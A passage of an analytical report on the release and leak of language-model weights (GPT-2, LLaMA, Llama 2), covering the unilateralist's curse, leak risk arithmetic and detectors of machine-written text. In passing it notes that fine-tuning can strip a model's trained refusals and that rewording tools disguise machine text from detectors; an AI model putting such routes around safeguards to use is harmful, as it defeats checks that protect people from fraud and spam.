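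Vicuna followed on 30 March, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. To stay within Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's parameters and LLaMA's, which anyone who wanted to run Vicuna had to add to the original weights. People without Meta's permission could still do this with the leaked weights.

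The academic projects would probably have gone ahead without the leak, since their teams could apply for the weights and their methods were mostly public. But without the leak they would have had far fewer users, and programmers would have had much less reason to improve llama.cpp. Some hobbyist projects clearly did depend on leaked copies, such as those that used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and chat with matches.

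Meta also benefited. In June Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that more efficient versions written by outsiders let Meta run its own models with much less computing power. He also thought that reputable companies had respected the ban on commercial use. The licence may therefore have still restrained companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect after it stopped restraining anyone else.

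### The senators' letter

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They conceded that open models stop a few companies from dominating the field and help outside researchers find flaws, but complained that Meta had distributed LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections when it should have known that the weights would spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

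The senators had a good case on this point, because the LLaMA paper and the accompanying documentation hardly discussed what would follow if the weights became public. They asked whether Meta had assessed that risk before the release, how many researchers it had approved and how it had chosen them. They also asked whether it had considered hosted access, which would have prevented this leak but also much of the research that Meta wanted to encourage.

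The senators' evidence of abuse was weaker. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, whereas LLaMA would write it. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, and fine-tuning could have removed any refusals that Meta had trained into LLaMA. The senators also noted that the Stanford group had taken down its Alpaca demonstration, which they attributed to false and troubling answers. A footnote in the signed copy of the letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023) cites a news story whose headline also gives rising costs as a reason.

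The senators wanted answers by 15 June. No reply from Meta appears to have become public.

### From the leak to Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 and dropped the restriction to approved researchers. People could download the weights and use them for free, including for business. Meta withheld the training data, and its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to keep out its largest competitors. It also did more about safety than in February, hiring outsiders to try to provoke harmful output, adding versions fine-tuned for conversation, and publishing a policy on prohibited uses.

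Goldman's article gives the fullest account of how Meta reached this decision, based largely on what Meta executives remembered in 2024. LeCun said that he and other leaders were surprised by how many researchers and developers wanted the leaked model. Some of them wrote directly to Zuckerberg, to LeCun and to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, urging Meta to open it. The leaders began holding weekly calls about whether to open the next version. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research lab, were in favour.

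Other executives worried that Meta could never charge for a product it had given away, and that it might face legal trouble if somebody used the model for hacking. They could also point out that scientists and senators had scolded the company over two earlier releases, presumably Galactica and LLaMA itself. The leak therefore gave both sides an argument. Zuckerberg listened to everyone and then, according to LeCun, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

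This supports the modest claim that the demand that followed the leak prompted the discussions that ended in an open release. The evidence comes from people who had wanted openness all along, and by 2024 the decision looked like a success, so they had reason to remember the leak as useful. Nobody at Meta has said on record that the company would have kept Llama 2 restricted without the leak. In its July announcement, Meta praised the demand for the first version and argued that openness makes AI safer, but did not mention the leak.

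There are also good reasons to think Meta was already heading this way. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether the company would publish its work openly. The LLaMA researchers deliberately used training data compatible with an open release. Jack Clark, who had tried to talk Leahy out of publishing in 2019 and had since co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the week after the leak that Meta was using open access to set itself apart from its competitors. It was behind OpenAI and Google and, unlike them, did not make its money by selling access to models. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that Zuckerberg defended openness to his staff in June. On Fridman's podcast that month, he said Meta had put off deciding on commercial release for the first LLaMA, and that the question for the next version was how to release it properly.

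The leak probably changed how Meta saw the choice between restricting and releasing its models. In February it could hope that requiring people to apply for the weights would bring most of the benefits of openness with less of the blame. By June it had taken the blame anyway, and Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, later compared the attempt to restrict the model to Swiss cheese. Meta had also seen outsiders improve the models for free, with little sign so far of the misuse that critics had predicted. Executives who already favoured openness could now argue that restricting Llama 2 in the same way would achieve very little. This is an inference from the order of events, and Meta might well have made the same decision if the weights had not leaked.

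Biderman warned in The Verge in March that ignoring the terms on which people shared their work would damage trust and make them less willing to release things. This did not happen at Meta, at least. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 requests to download the new models in the first week.

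## The view that one actor was enough: the unilateralist's curse

Each delay ended when one party acted. Six groups had built or attempted something like the largest GPT-2 and withheld their biggest models before Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, and the LLaMA files became public because one person posted them. When many people can each do something alone and disagree about whether it is wise, the most enthusiastic of them decides for everyone, even if all of them are sensible and mean well.

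Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), three years before GPT-2. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

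Another of their examples is closer to GPT-2. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each chose to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

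### Why somebody usually acts

Suppose N parties could each publish a model's weights. Publishing has a true value to the world, V, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each party forms an estimate equal to V plus an error of its own, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. They all want what is best for everyone, and their errors are independent, meaning that one party's error can't be used to predict another's.

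If V is −1, a party publishes only if its error is greater than +1. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no greater than x. Each party then holds back with probability F(−V), all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, and the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues use errors from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero in which about two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. F(1), the probability that an error is below 1, is then about 0.84, so a single party wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so somebody publishes 58% of the time. With ten parties, somebody publishes 82% of the time.

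| True value of publishing | 1 party | 5 parties | 10 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | over 99% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 90% |

The most optimistic of ten parties overestimates V by about 1.5 on average, so it would typically value a release worth −1 at about +0.5. The average of the ten estimates would be much more accurate than most of the parties' own estimates. But when any party can publish alone, the release depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets more accurate.

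Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The winning bidder is usually the one who overestimated the item's value the most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the people who valued the item less may include everyone else in the world who took an interest in it.

The curse hardly affects good releases. If V is +1, the release fails to happen only if all five parties are too pessimistic, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Very harmful releases are also less of a problem, at least in small groups, because few people misjudge them. For five parties, the expected loss (the chance of release times the harm) is 0.42 when V is −0.5, 0.58 when it is −1, and 0.22 when it is −2. The curse therefore does the most damage when a release is bad enough to matter but not so bad that everyone can tell.

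If V was −1 for all eight groups that trained or attempted something like GPT-2 in 2019, the chance that at least one would publish was 75%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows what V was, and eight may be the wrong number for N. Leahy thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did if somebody had lent them the hardware. But N includes only people who seriously consider publishing, and there may be far fewer of them.

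A later case suggests as much. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a text generator on 3.3 million threads from a 4chan board notorious for hate speech. He let it post there about 15,000 times in a day, then put the model on Hugging Face, where people copied it before the site disabled downloads. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, a forum post about the episode, suggests it as a case study in the unilateralist's curse, but its writer was surprised that apparently nobody had done it sooner. A great many people could have, but most had presumably never thought of it or never wanted to.

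### Talking, discounting and following a rule

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People who act for the common good, and know that others could take the same step alone, should lower their willingness to take it by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. This is often impractical, since the parties may not know who the others are, and explaining why something is dangerous can mean revealing it. People may also still disagree once they are informed.

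Leahy's week in June 2019 is a good example of this approach working. He announced his plan early enough for people to argue with him, and Shlegeris persuaded him to consider the effect on publication norms, which he had left out. This differs somewhat from the process Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which the parties correct each other's estimates of the same thing. Leahy wrote afterwards that he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2.

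The Brown students had no such discussion with OpenAI, but they did not act entirely alone. Two other computer scientists at Brown, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, also signed the post in which Gokaslan and colleagues announced the release. But people who work on a project together tend to agree that it is worth doing, so the four signatures are weak evidence that four people independently reached the same judgement.

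The second remedy requires no communication. Each party asks what it would believe if its decision were the one that mattered. Its decision matters only if everybody else has held back, which is evidence that publishing is a bad idea. A careful bidder in an auction does something similar by bidding less than the item seems to be worth.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each party should be if V comes from a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad releases are equally likely. With two parties, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold is 1. If four parties use that threshold and V is −1, the chance of a release falls from about 50% to 9%. A release worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time. The parties need only a rough idea of how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this reasoning reliably,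 and nobody has a number for V outside textbook examples.

Gokaslan and Cohen could have reasoned this way without any arithmetic. OpenAI had just announced that several groups had replicated GPT-2 without publishing a full-size model. Their restraint would have been strong evidence against publishing if each group had independently decided that publishing would do harm. But few of them seem to have held back for that reason, so their decisions were weak evidence about whether the release would do harm.

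The third remedy is to follow a rule about who decides, while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule helps. They point out that a group would do better even if it let its tallest member decide, because one person is less likely to make a mistake than the most optimistic of five. Under the same assumptions as before, different procedures give five parties the following chances of publishing:

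| How the five parties decide | Chance of publishing if V is −1 | Chance of publishing if V is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| The tallest decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

More realistic rules include obeying existing laws and customs, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go and acting on that. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the safety problems together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work in February 1975.

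Leahy came close to this third remedy too, since he withheld the model while keeping most of his opinions about it. It is less clear whom he was deferring to, because most of the people who wrote to him wanted the model released, and following the majority would have meant publishing it.

The result depends heavily on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people able to take the step, because they are often easy to identify, but recognize that this can skew the result. Someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous to build never becomes able to release it, and so has no vote, while the people who thought it was fine to build do. They also consider including everyone the decision would affect. In 2019 that would have meant consulting people who had never heard of a language model but might receive more spam because of one.

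Bostrom and colleagues worry that a great many people could replicate GPT-2, and would have each of them be more careful. Gokaslan and colleagues started from the same fact but saw little use in one group holding back. They had a point, because the principle of conformity removes the curse only if everybody follows it. When V is −1 and nine other people act on their own estimates, a tenth who holds back reduces the chance of a release from 82% to 79%.

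This is a good reason for one person to doubt that holding back will achieve much, but a weaker reason to publish. It applies to everyone in the group, and if all ten accept it, the weights are certain to be released. Leahy had noticed this, and thought his own decision mattered mostly as an example to others.

### How well the two cases fit

The unilateralist's curse requires people who share an aim. In 2019 most of those involved said they did, although careers, curiosity and Google's wish to promote its chips also played a part. In a footnote to an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) distinguish two ways in which self-interested people can make a choice that is bad for everyone. They may misjudge what is good for themselves, or judge it correctly when it conflicts with the common good. More discussion can correct a misjudgment but will do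 little about a conflict of interest.

The GPT-2 episode fits the assumption of independent errors less well. Everyone had read the same announcement, and after the Grover paper many researchers repeated the argument that people need large language models to detect machine-written text. If this argument was wrong, those researchers all made the same error. Shared errors weaken the curse. If half of the variation in the errors is common to all five parties, the chance that somebody publishes when V is −1 falls from 58% to about 41%. If all the parties make the same error, the chance stays at 16% however many of them there are. But shared errors also make voting less useful, because when one party is wrong, the majority probably is too.

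Nobody could take back the weights in either case. Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder when people can undo an action, but still present because they may waste effort undoing it or fight over it. Hugging Face tried to limit Kilcher's model after others had copied it, which shows how little can be done to undo a release of weights.

The size of V is more awkward for this view. OpenAI had already said it planned to publish the largest GPT-2 within a few months, so the students were choosing between a release in August and one in the autumn. The curse makes a mistake likely in such a case, but even if GPT-2 was quite dangerous, releasing it some ten weeks early probably did little harm apart from its effect on publication norms.

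The LLaMA leaker's aims are unknown. Whoever posted the files on an anonymous message board may have believed that powerful models should belong to everyone, wanted attention, or just enjoyed annoying Meta. In discussing leaks, Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the Vietnam War. He clearly acted for what he thought was the public good. If the LLaMA leaker had similar reasons, the curse applies. Otherwise, the problem was that Meta trusted someone it shouldn't have.

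The leaker also broke Meta's licence. The principle that well-meaning people should follow collective rules does nothing to stop someone who accepts a rule and then breaks it.

### Leaks and weakest links

The LLaMA leak looks more like a *weakest-link* problem, in which the least reliable member determines how safe the group is. As an illustration, suppose Meta approved 1,000 applicants and each independently had a 0.1% chance of letting the files out. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

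This is the same arithmetic as the curse, but the 0.1% measures something different. The 16% in the earlier example is the chance that an honest person who has thought about a release misjudges its value. The 0.1% covers every way the files could end up on the internet, including malice, a joke, a stolen laptop or a colleague with access to a shared folder. A recipient could cause a leak even while knowing it would be harmful.

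The remedies therefore differ. A discussion or vote among Meta's 1,000 recipients on whether LLaMA was dangerous would have helped little, because it would have persuaded only the 999 who were going to keep the files private anyway. Meta could have approved fewer people. With 100 recipients, each with the same 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10%. Meta could also have made each recipient less likely to leak, through better checks or a credible threat of identifying the leaker. But to bring the risk below 5% with 1,000 recipients, each one's chance of leaking would have to be under about 1 in 20,000, which an application form cannot establish about a stranger.

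Discussion could do more in 2019 because the people involved were still deciding what to do and were willing to explain themselves. Leahy's case shows that one conversation could change such a decision. Solaiman and colleagues, in OpenAI's report, contrast him with the two Brown students who went ahead. OpenAI might have changed the students' minds by answering their emails, though they had arguments of their own and might have published anyway.

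### If the release did little harm

Bostrom and colleagues worry about releases whose true value is negative. If GPT-2 was nearly harmless, as many researchers said at the time, the students judged the situation correctly, the groups that held back were too cautious, and there was no curse. This report covers the evidence on harm later, but some of the argument does not depend on it.

A good outcome does not by itself show that a decision was good. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about a gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll and happens to win. The absence of visible damage from GPT-2 neither refutes nor supports the view that publishing was unwise given what people knew in August 2019. Anyone who blames the curse for this release needs some reason to think that V was negative at the time.

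OpenAI's warnings are one such reason, but OpenAI could be wrong too. Jack Clark, who had led its policy team, looked back at the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) and described "wild-eyed technologists" who made "very confident claims" about safety and policy. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) highlights Clark's use of a traders' saying about such forecasts, that you can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Perhaps OpenAI was right about language models in general and wrong about this one. Such a forecast supports caution about some future model but does not make V negative for GPT-2.

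Shlegeris's argument gives another reason, since it counts damage to publication norms as part of V. This makes a negative V much easier to argue for and much harder to check, because the harm would lie in what developers did years later. Anyone who relies on the argument should be able to name a later release that a developer would have delayed if the students had waited, and nobody seems to have found one.

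People who defied their peers have also done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, admitting that history might not have gone better if everyone had always followed their principle. Their example is Ellsberg, since most people with his security clearance presumably thought he should keep quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, emphasizes this admission.

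Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that in the past other pressures made people too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They think those pressures are weaker in modern science, which rewards originality and being first.

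This last answer fits university AI researchers in 2019 better than it fits large companies, which had reputations to protect and so had reason to hold back even if publishing was harmless. Because one group leaned towards release and the other against it, it is hard to say which way the field as a whole was biased.

The 2013 draft by Bostrom and colleagues contains another objection, which the published version doesn't make as a separate point. Making it easier for people to act together also strengthens groups that are already powerful, and some of those groups are bad. The draft's example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which the public would prefer to see fall apart whenever one boss gets annoyed. Few people would put OpenAI in that category, but the researchers who resented company labs in 2019 made a milder version of the same complaint, since a habit of waiting for OpenAI's permission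 would have given the company some control over everyone else's work.

### Was the restraint collective?

OpenAI made its February 2019 decision alone, and the other groups followed mostly out of courtesy or concern for their image. They never held a meeting at which they agreed to wait.

A few people tried to arrange something more formal. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers from several organisations discussed whether company labs should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them, but they did not agree. Crootof (2019) was still calling for such norms in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* on 24 October, two weeks before OpenAI published the largest GPT-2.

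So Gokaslan and Cohen broke no agreement. It was arguably OpenAI that departed from custom, because AI researchers normally published their models. Bostrom and colleagues partly anticipate this. They ask people to defer to an existing custom only if the curse would disappear when everyone followed it, and it would not disappear if everyone published everything. But they give no reason why a researcher should treat one company's recent experiment as a rule instead.

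The unilateralist's curse can apply even when nobody has agreed to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues require only that several people can each act alone and that the result affects the others. Thomas Austin's neighbours had never agreed to keep rabbits out of Australia before he released his. Nobody decided together on the restraint of 2019 either, but it was collective in the sense that it lasted only as long as everyone kept to it.

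The lack of agreement does more to limit what the episode can show. The curse explains releases that most of the group would have judged unwise. Few of the teams that could have published seem to have shared OpenAI's fears, so a majority of them might well have approved the students' release. Gokaslan and Cohen may have differed from the others less in their opinion of GPT-2 than in their willingness to act on it before OpenAI did.

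Waiting for OpenAI also resembles the rule that the tallest person decides, since OpenAI set the date for everybody else because it happened to be first. That can still be better than letting the most optimistic group choose, provided that OpenAI's judgement was about as good as anyone's. Nobody organised a vote, which would have been better.

Meta's restraint in 2023 rested on firmer commitments, since each recipient had accepted a licence. But each had made a separate promise to Meta. The recipients had not chosen the policy and had no say in when it would end, and most of them could not have known who the others were. Meta had given them little reason to feel responsible to each other for keeping the weights private.

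## The view that the weights should have been open

The unilateralist's curse matters only if publishing was a mistake. Many people who published language models in 2019, or urged OpenAI to release GPT-2, thought the mistake was keeping it private. Supporters of the LLaMA leak and of Meta's later releases have made a similar argument.

Advocates of openness differed over what OpenAI should release and when. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, wrote *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* five days after the GPT-2 announcement. He accepted that a short delay might make sense for an especially dangerous model, but asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wanted OpenAI to give the full model to at least academics. Jeremy Howard made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day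 threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, but admitted he did not know whether it was right. Rowan Zellers argued for openness but kept his own largest model off the internet for months. Only Gokaslan, Cohen and the Salesforce researchers published a full-size model immediately.

Their reasons come down to four arguments. The one about defence has the most evidence behind it.

### Withholding mostly stops honest people

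A government running a disinformation campaign can pay for its own language model, while a doctoral student or a small company usually can't. Withholding the weights would then deny the model to people with honest uses for it without stopping the most dangerous users.

Howard made this argument the day after the announcement, before anyone had replicated GPT-2. He guessed that one training run would cost about $50,000 and that trial and error would double that. He thought a foreign power would readily spend that much to influence an election. Zellers applied the same reasoning to his own model in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so he expected a serious adversary to ignore his weights and train something much bigger.

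Mark Zuckerberg added the risk of theft to the case for open weights in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that foreign governments are good at spying, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies could do little to stop them. He thought closed models would leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups went without. Meta's own LLaMA weights had leaked quickly in 2023, though probably through an approved applicant and not a spy.

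Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this argument considers only the most capable abusers. They think a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. Each part of a publication has its own zone. Code helps weaker programmers most, because experts could work it out from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

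Neither the doctoral student nor the small-time fraudster has 50,000 dollars to spare, so free weights help both of them. The argument therefore gives a good reason to think that withholding GPT-2 would not stop Russia, but no reason to think that it hurts honest people more than it hurts fraudsters. That depends on what each group can do with the model.

Gokaslan and colleagues also justified their release by saying that their replication was "not unique". Shevlane and Dafoe accept this argument where potential abusers could build the model themselves. They reject the related argument that another researcher will publish soon anyway, because every researcher in the field could say the same. They think each researcher should ask what the whole field should decide. This approach is close to the principle of conformity and has the same weakness.

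### Defenders need the model

Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing the model. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. People will use language models to write propaganda and spam, whatever researchers publish.
2. Websites can defend themselves by detecting machine-written text automatically.
3. The best detector is a model similar to the one that wrote the text.
4. Defenders therefore need the weights of strong models, and publishing them is the surest way to provide them.

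Most people who argued this way were borrowing from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker, waits for a fix, and then tells everyone. Gokaslan pointed out to Shevlane that the wait is often only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, when his own team published CTRL he said that they were dangerous, and that this was a reason for researchers to have them.

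### The Grover experiment

The evidence for the third step comes from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). The paper treats detection as a contest between an adversary, who uses Grover to write fake news, and a verifier, who has to label each article as human- or machine-written.

The Grover researchers generated machine-written counterparts to 10,000 news articles from April 2019 and took another 10,000 articles as human-written examples. They trained each detector on half of these 20,000 articles and tested it on 8,000 of the rest, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. To turn Grover into a detector, they took a copy from slightly earlier in its training and trained it to output a label. The adversary's generator had a setting for how many unlikely words it could choose, and for each detector they used whichever of six values fooled it most.

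These are the results on articles written by the largest Grover, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model that analyses text | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| FastText, a much simpler program | 11 million | 63.8% |

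The researchers summarised this as 92% for Grover against 73% for the best alternative, although the best alternative in the table reached only 70%. Much of the gap comes from Grover's larger size. The researchers had no other detector with 1.5 billion parameters to compare it with, partly because OpenAI had not released one. At 355 million parameters, Grover beats GPT-2 by about nine points, and some of that may be because Grover was trained on news and GPT-2 on all sorts of web pages.

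After being trained to detect its own articles, Grover also recognised news written by another developer's model, the largest GPT-2, with 96% accuracy.

The relative size of the detector and the generator is a problem for Zellers's argument. Accuracy was above 98% when the detector was larger, but fell below 81% when the generator was larger. Zellers expected serious adversaries to train something bigger than Grover. A defender who had downloaded Grover would then have a detector smaller than the generator, and would have to pay for a bigger model too.

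When the verifier had seen very few articles from the adversary's model, its accuracy stayed around 50%, but adding thousands of articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some model of the same type. However, it supports publishing the smaller models, which OpenAI was already doing with GPT-2.

### OpenAI's own detector

Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a public model from Facebook that analyses text but isn't designed to write it. The detector recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, despite being at most a quarter of its size. It also beat a detector they built from a GPT-2 model of the same size as RoBERTa. They noted that this partly contradicts the Grover result.

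The RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2's output. OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of the model in May 2019, while it was still withholding the weights of the two largest. An outsider could therefore have built a good detector for the largest GPT-2 without having its weights.

Zellers could reasonably reply that the samples cover only the settings and subjects OpenAI chose, and that detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar text. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on text generated with one common setting did no better than guessing on text generated with another. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, an earlier detector's accuracy dropped to 76%. A defender with the weights could train on samples in every style, but an attacker with the weights could look for styles the defender had missed.

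Publishing a detector also helps attackers. The Grover team tried using its detector to discard easily spotted articles, and the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but released its own detector's code anyway.

A detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. If one article in 100 on a website is machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so about 84% of its flags would be false. Accuracy also fell below 90% for passages shorter than about 70 words, which includes most comments and social media posts.

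A detector can still help if it rarely labels human text as machine-written. When researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, the detector Grover missed most of the output but almost never mislabelled human text. They pointed out that if Grover flagged even one or two per cent of a group's posts, there would be good reason to suspect the rest.

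### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Detectors did poorly at first against newer models. In January 2023 OpenAI released one that recognised only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and it withdrew the tool that July. By 2025 the best detectors were much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, compared three commercial detectors and a free one. The best commercial detector made very few mistakes on longer passages, and the free one was far less reliable.

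Companies that sell detectors can train them on text from hosted models such as ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has never published. The progress in detection since 2019 therefore counts against the claim that defenders need the weights, but it doesn't prove that detection will keep working. A detector that did well in 2025 may do worse on the output of models released in 2026 until its makers retrain it, and other companies sell programs that reword machine-written text to disguise it.

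Detecting machine-written text is also less useful than it was in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues noted even then that honest uses of language models would make it harder to catch abuse this way. In 2026 many people use AI to draft ordinary emails and reports, so machine authorship is weak evidence that a text is deceptive.

### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

Zhang proposed a different defence, public awareness, which needs no detector. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin had his enemies erased from pictures when few people knew this was possible. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society coped because everyone had heard of Photoshop.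 Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

Eric Zelikman replied less than two weeks later, also in The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He thought Photoshop was a poor precedent because fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also has a gap. People need to know that such a model exists, but OpenAI had already told them so in February without releasing it. Howard answered that a tool remains abstract and mysterious to people who can't try it. That is true, but a public demonstration would let them try it without the weights.

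The early evidence on whether people adapt is mixed. Solaiman and colleagues describe a survey in which people noticed mistakes in GPT-2's articles but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. In an experiment, people with no training raised their accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72% when a program highlighted the improbable words.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask more generally when a publication helps defenders more than attackers. For each group, they consider whether its members would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they also consider how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread.

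Software flaws do well on all of these. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. By contrast, when in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves.

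They think AI is often more like the locks, because it tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case they describe, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out a fix for that. Software might detect the fake, but using it would require somebody to monitor private calls. Large platforms such as Facebook are the defenders best placed to act, and they already employ researchers who could build such models themselves, so publication adds less to their defences than it might seem.

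They tentatively conclude that publishing risky AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Because they measured nothing, their conclusion is a reason to doubt the comparison with software but not a finding about GPT-2. They also left out the other benefits of publishing, which could outweigh the harm to security.

In February 2019, EFF had also rejected the comparison with software but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that the weakness lay in society as a whole, so OpenAI had no software maker to warn, secrecy would fix nothing, and people needed to learn about the problem as soon as possible. Which conclusion follows depends on how well people can adapt. If they learn quickly, early release lets them adapt sooner, but if their only protection is to distrust everything they read, including what is true, it mostly brings on that harmful distrust sooner.

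Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing Grover's generator along with its detector would make the world safer, when giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make it more dangerous. Zellers agreed that he wouldn't give everyone machine guns, but he thought the analogy failed because the guns should go to researchers, who could study them and design better protection.

Shevlane was not persuaded that a weapon always contains clues to a defence against it. Zellers's answer also supports only giving researchers the weights, as he did with the largest Grover, which he had shared with more than 30 teams by July 2019. It doesn't justify the Brown students' release or the LLaMA leak, both of which gave the weights to everybody. Zellers conceded to Shevlane that detectors were not a complete answer, since platforms have to use them and the public has to care.

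### Science needs results that others can check

Scientists trust a result more when other people can repeat it. Few university groups can afford to train a large language model, so without the weights they have to take the developer's word for what the model can do. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave this as a reason in *CTRL* for publishing every version of Salesforce's model. Zhang conceded that everyone would believe OpenAI, but thought less honest labs would exploit a custom of publishing claims without evidence.

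Open weights also save researchers from starting from scratch. EFF pointed to BERT, which had already led to a wave of new research even though Google had published it less than six months before GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted a public model of GPT-2's size that others could improve and compare with their own.

This is a strong argument, but it supports releasing more than the weights. Gokaslan and Cohen repeated OpenAI's result without the weights, and could have done so more easily if OpenAI had said more about its data. Weights let others test what a finished model does, but checking how the developer made it requires the data and training code, which Meta and most other developers of open-weight models keep private. The argument also does little to justify the LLaMA leak, because academics could already apply for the weights.

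A doctoral student at Berkeley who favoured openness pointed out a drawback of it to Shevlane. When researchers explore a public model together, they find out what it can do, including whether people can misuse it, but by then it is too late to withhold the model.

### One company should not decide alone

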